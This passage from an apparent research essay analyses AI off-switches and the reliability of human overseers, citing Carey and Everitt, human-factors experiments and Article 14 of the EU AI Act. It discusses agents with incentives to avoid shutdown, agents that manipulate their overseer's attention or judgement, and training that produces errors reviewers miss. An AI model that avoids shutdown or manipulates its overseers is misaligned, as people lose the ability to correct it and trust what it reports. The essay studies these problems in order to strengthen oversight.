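But wrong approvals are a large part of the problem, and a switch triggered by silence does not catch them. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. An overseer can also keep the switch from triggering without paying attention, by putting a weight on the pedal or clicking "continue" every ten minutes.

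The calculation assumes that stopping is harmless. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that shutdown may achieve little if the system has already passed its work to other agents.

Frequent unnecessary stops also give some agents a reason to avoid the switch. Suppose the overseer in the example responds only half the time, silence stops the agent, and a harmful action loses 10. The robot in the off-switch game then expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.45 from acting alone. So a dead-man's switch needs either an agent that defers even when it expects more from acting alone, like Nayebi's, or a mechanism outside the agent's control.

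OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a limited version of this default.

### Making the agent keep its overseer informed

Instead of changing the person's job, a designer can give the agent the task of keeping the person able to do it. Carey and Everitt analyse four algorithms, which differ in how they treat the overseer:

| Algorithm | What the agent does | What it needs for the person to stay in control |
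|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Plans as if no shutdown request will come, with compensation if one does | The plan happens to leave the person vigilant and the agent still able to stop |
| Causal indifference | Prepares for both a request and no request, ignoring its own influence on which comes | The plan happens to leave the person vigilant |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Learns what the person values and pursues it | Among other things, the agent knows the person's values by the time it must decide whether to stop |
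| Constrained optimisation | Pursues its task only by plans that keep it obedient and cautious and the person vigilant | The agent can predict when the person will lapse |

The two indifference methods assume that the overseer stays vigilant, which human-factors research puts in doubt. Constrained optimisation needs the probability that the overseer lapses under each plan the agent might follow, and nobody has a human-factors model that covers an AI agent's possible plans.

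The algorithm requires certainty, so if the employee misses even one warranted refusal in a thousand, the agent can follow only plans that never create a situation in which a refusal is warranted and could be missed. The algorithm then relies on the agent's judgement about which actions are harmful. A looser version might allow a small lapse rate, but its guarantee would be weaker.

An agent that manages its overseer's attention could inform or steer them. Suppose the company's agent notices thirty quick approvals in a row. It could tell the employee that no other copy of the next folder exists, hold its message until they return from a break, or use alarming language. Any of these could satisfy the vigilance condition, which does not rule out manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. They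 define behaviour rather than intent partly because outsiders can test behaviour more easily.

Signal detection theory can partly test whether a message informs the overseer or pressures them. Information should improve the overseer's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell harmful requests from good ones, while pressure shifts their threshold so that they refuse more or fewer requests of both kinds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, sensitivity was about 1.3 on the usual scale with the plainest message and 1.8 with the best one, but the best message also lowered the threshold for refusing, so people refused more good requests too.

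An employer may welcome an agent that makes its overseer more cautious, because missing a bad action does more harm than refusing a good one. But such an agent can also make the overseer less cautious, and ordinary training may reward that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises work to look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. An agent that learns from approvals should therefore not design its own approval messages. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

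### Letting the agent stop itself

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse on average than stopping, given what the person knows, whether or not the person asks it to. It may also stop more often than necessary. Such an agent is beneficial if stopping does no harm on average. The proof is nearly the same as for an agent that obeys a vigilant person, but without any assumption about what the person does.

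This means the argument no longer depends on the tired employee, but it also weakens human control, as Carey and Everitt illustrate with a chatbot. The chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what the user wants, then does the opposite of what the user asks. It stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. If the user came to want simply to be obeyed, the same behaviour would be worth −1, while shutting down would be worth 0. An agent that both obeys and keeps the person vigilant does not have this weakness.

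Shutdown alignment also requires the agent to be right about what the person values. Milli and colleagues similarly found that a robot that overrules poor orders does better only if its model of the person is good.

### Trusting the person or trusting the agent

Letting an agent stop on its own judgement, rather than wait for a person, makes its safety depend on its values instead of that person's attention. But people want an off-switch in case those values are wrong.

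Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must keep the person vigilant and obey their requests if it is uncertain about the person's values, can reliably shut itself down, does not stop every time and does no harm on average by stopping. Such an agent therefore cannot replace an unreliable overseer, although an agent that knew the person's values exactly would hardly need an overseer.

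One reply is that the two safeguards can back each other up. In the earlier example, ten of 100 requests were harmful and the employee caught four or five. If the agent's own check withdraws five of the ten, harmful requests become rarer, so the employee catches only one or two of the remaining five. Together, the check and the employee still stop six or seven. The gain shrinks if the harmful requests the agent misses are also the ones that look most convincing to the employee, which seems likely when the employee depends on the agent's description.

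Another reply is that stopping when in doubt takes less knowledge than acting well. An agent can notice that it doesn't know what a folder contains without knowing how much the contracts are worth. This works when the agent is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong, as with Carey's faulty robot, where a sign error made the worst outcome look best.

The least demanding reply for either side is to limit the harm a lapse can do. The company's agent could move folders to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, so that a wrong approval could still be reversed a week later. In the earlier bound, a lapse could lower the outcome by up to 80, the gap between the best outcome (40) and the worst (−40), so with one lapse in 100 decisions the average could not fall below −0.8. If outcomes lay between −10 and 10, a lapse could lower the outcome by at most 20, and the same floor would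 hold with one lapse in 25 decisions. Carey and Everitt mention training methods that favour small or reversible effects without needing to know the person's exact values.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that the auditor has already read. But Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions irreversible, so a company that asked for approval only for those would send about eight requests for every thousand actions. Someone would still have to identify the irreversible actions correctly in advance.

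### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law mostly tries to support the overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions people make. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two people must generally confirm a match separately.

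These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the company's file-deleting agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard. When Skitka taught students about the bias, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the aid had not announced. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and does not require anyone to test overseers with planted errors. The EU's rules for baggage screeners do attach consequences to a measured hit rate, so lawmakers already have a stricter model to follow.

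### What a corrigibility paper would have to report

A paper that claims an off-switch benefits people could answer the human-factors objection by basing its model of the overseer on measured performance instead of assumptions. It would need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because changing the threshold for intervening lowers one and raises the other. It would also need to report how rare the harmful actions were when these rates were measured, how many requests people had already answered, what the message showed them, and what else they were doing.

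The benefit result can then include those rates. Suppose again that a harmful action loses 40 and a good one gains 1. With miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, an agent that always waits does net good as long as the harmful share of its actions stays below

(1 − f) / (1 − f + 40m)

The experiments already described give these limits:

| Overseer | m | f | Harmful share below which waiting does net good |
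|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, if they refused no good commands | 86% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest message | 55.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 40% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best message | 24.2% | 14.2% | 8.1% |

The last three limits are probably too generous, because harmful or unrequested actions were far more common in those experiments than they would be from a well-made agent. A paper should therefore measure the rates when such actions are as rare as they would be in practice, or show how much worse the rates can get before its conclusion fails.

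Researchers have begun to report results for AI supervisors in roughly this way. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays agents' work with an AI supervisor that can step in. It scores each supervisor on how much damage it prevents, minus a penalty for interruptions, and gives the false-alarm rate on 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. One of the five supervisors stepped in on 8 of those 25. The supervisors ranked the same under all four interruption penalties tested, so the ranking did not depend on which of the four was used.

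Overman and Bayati's tool-use experiment could likewise replace the language model that plays the person with error rates from real users of the same interface. Nayebi's benefit theorem could state the miss rate at which the benefit disappears, and an experiment could then check whether the people who will answer the agent's requests stay below that rate on both the first request and the two-hundredth.
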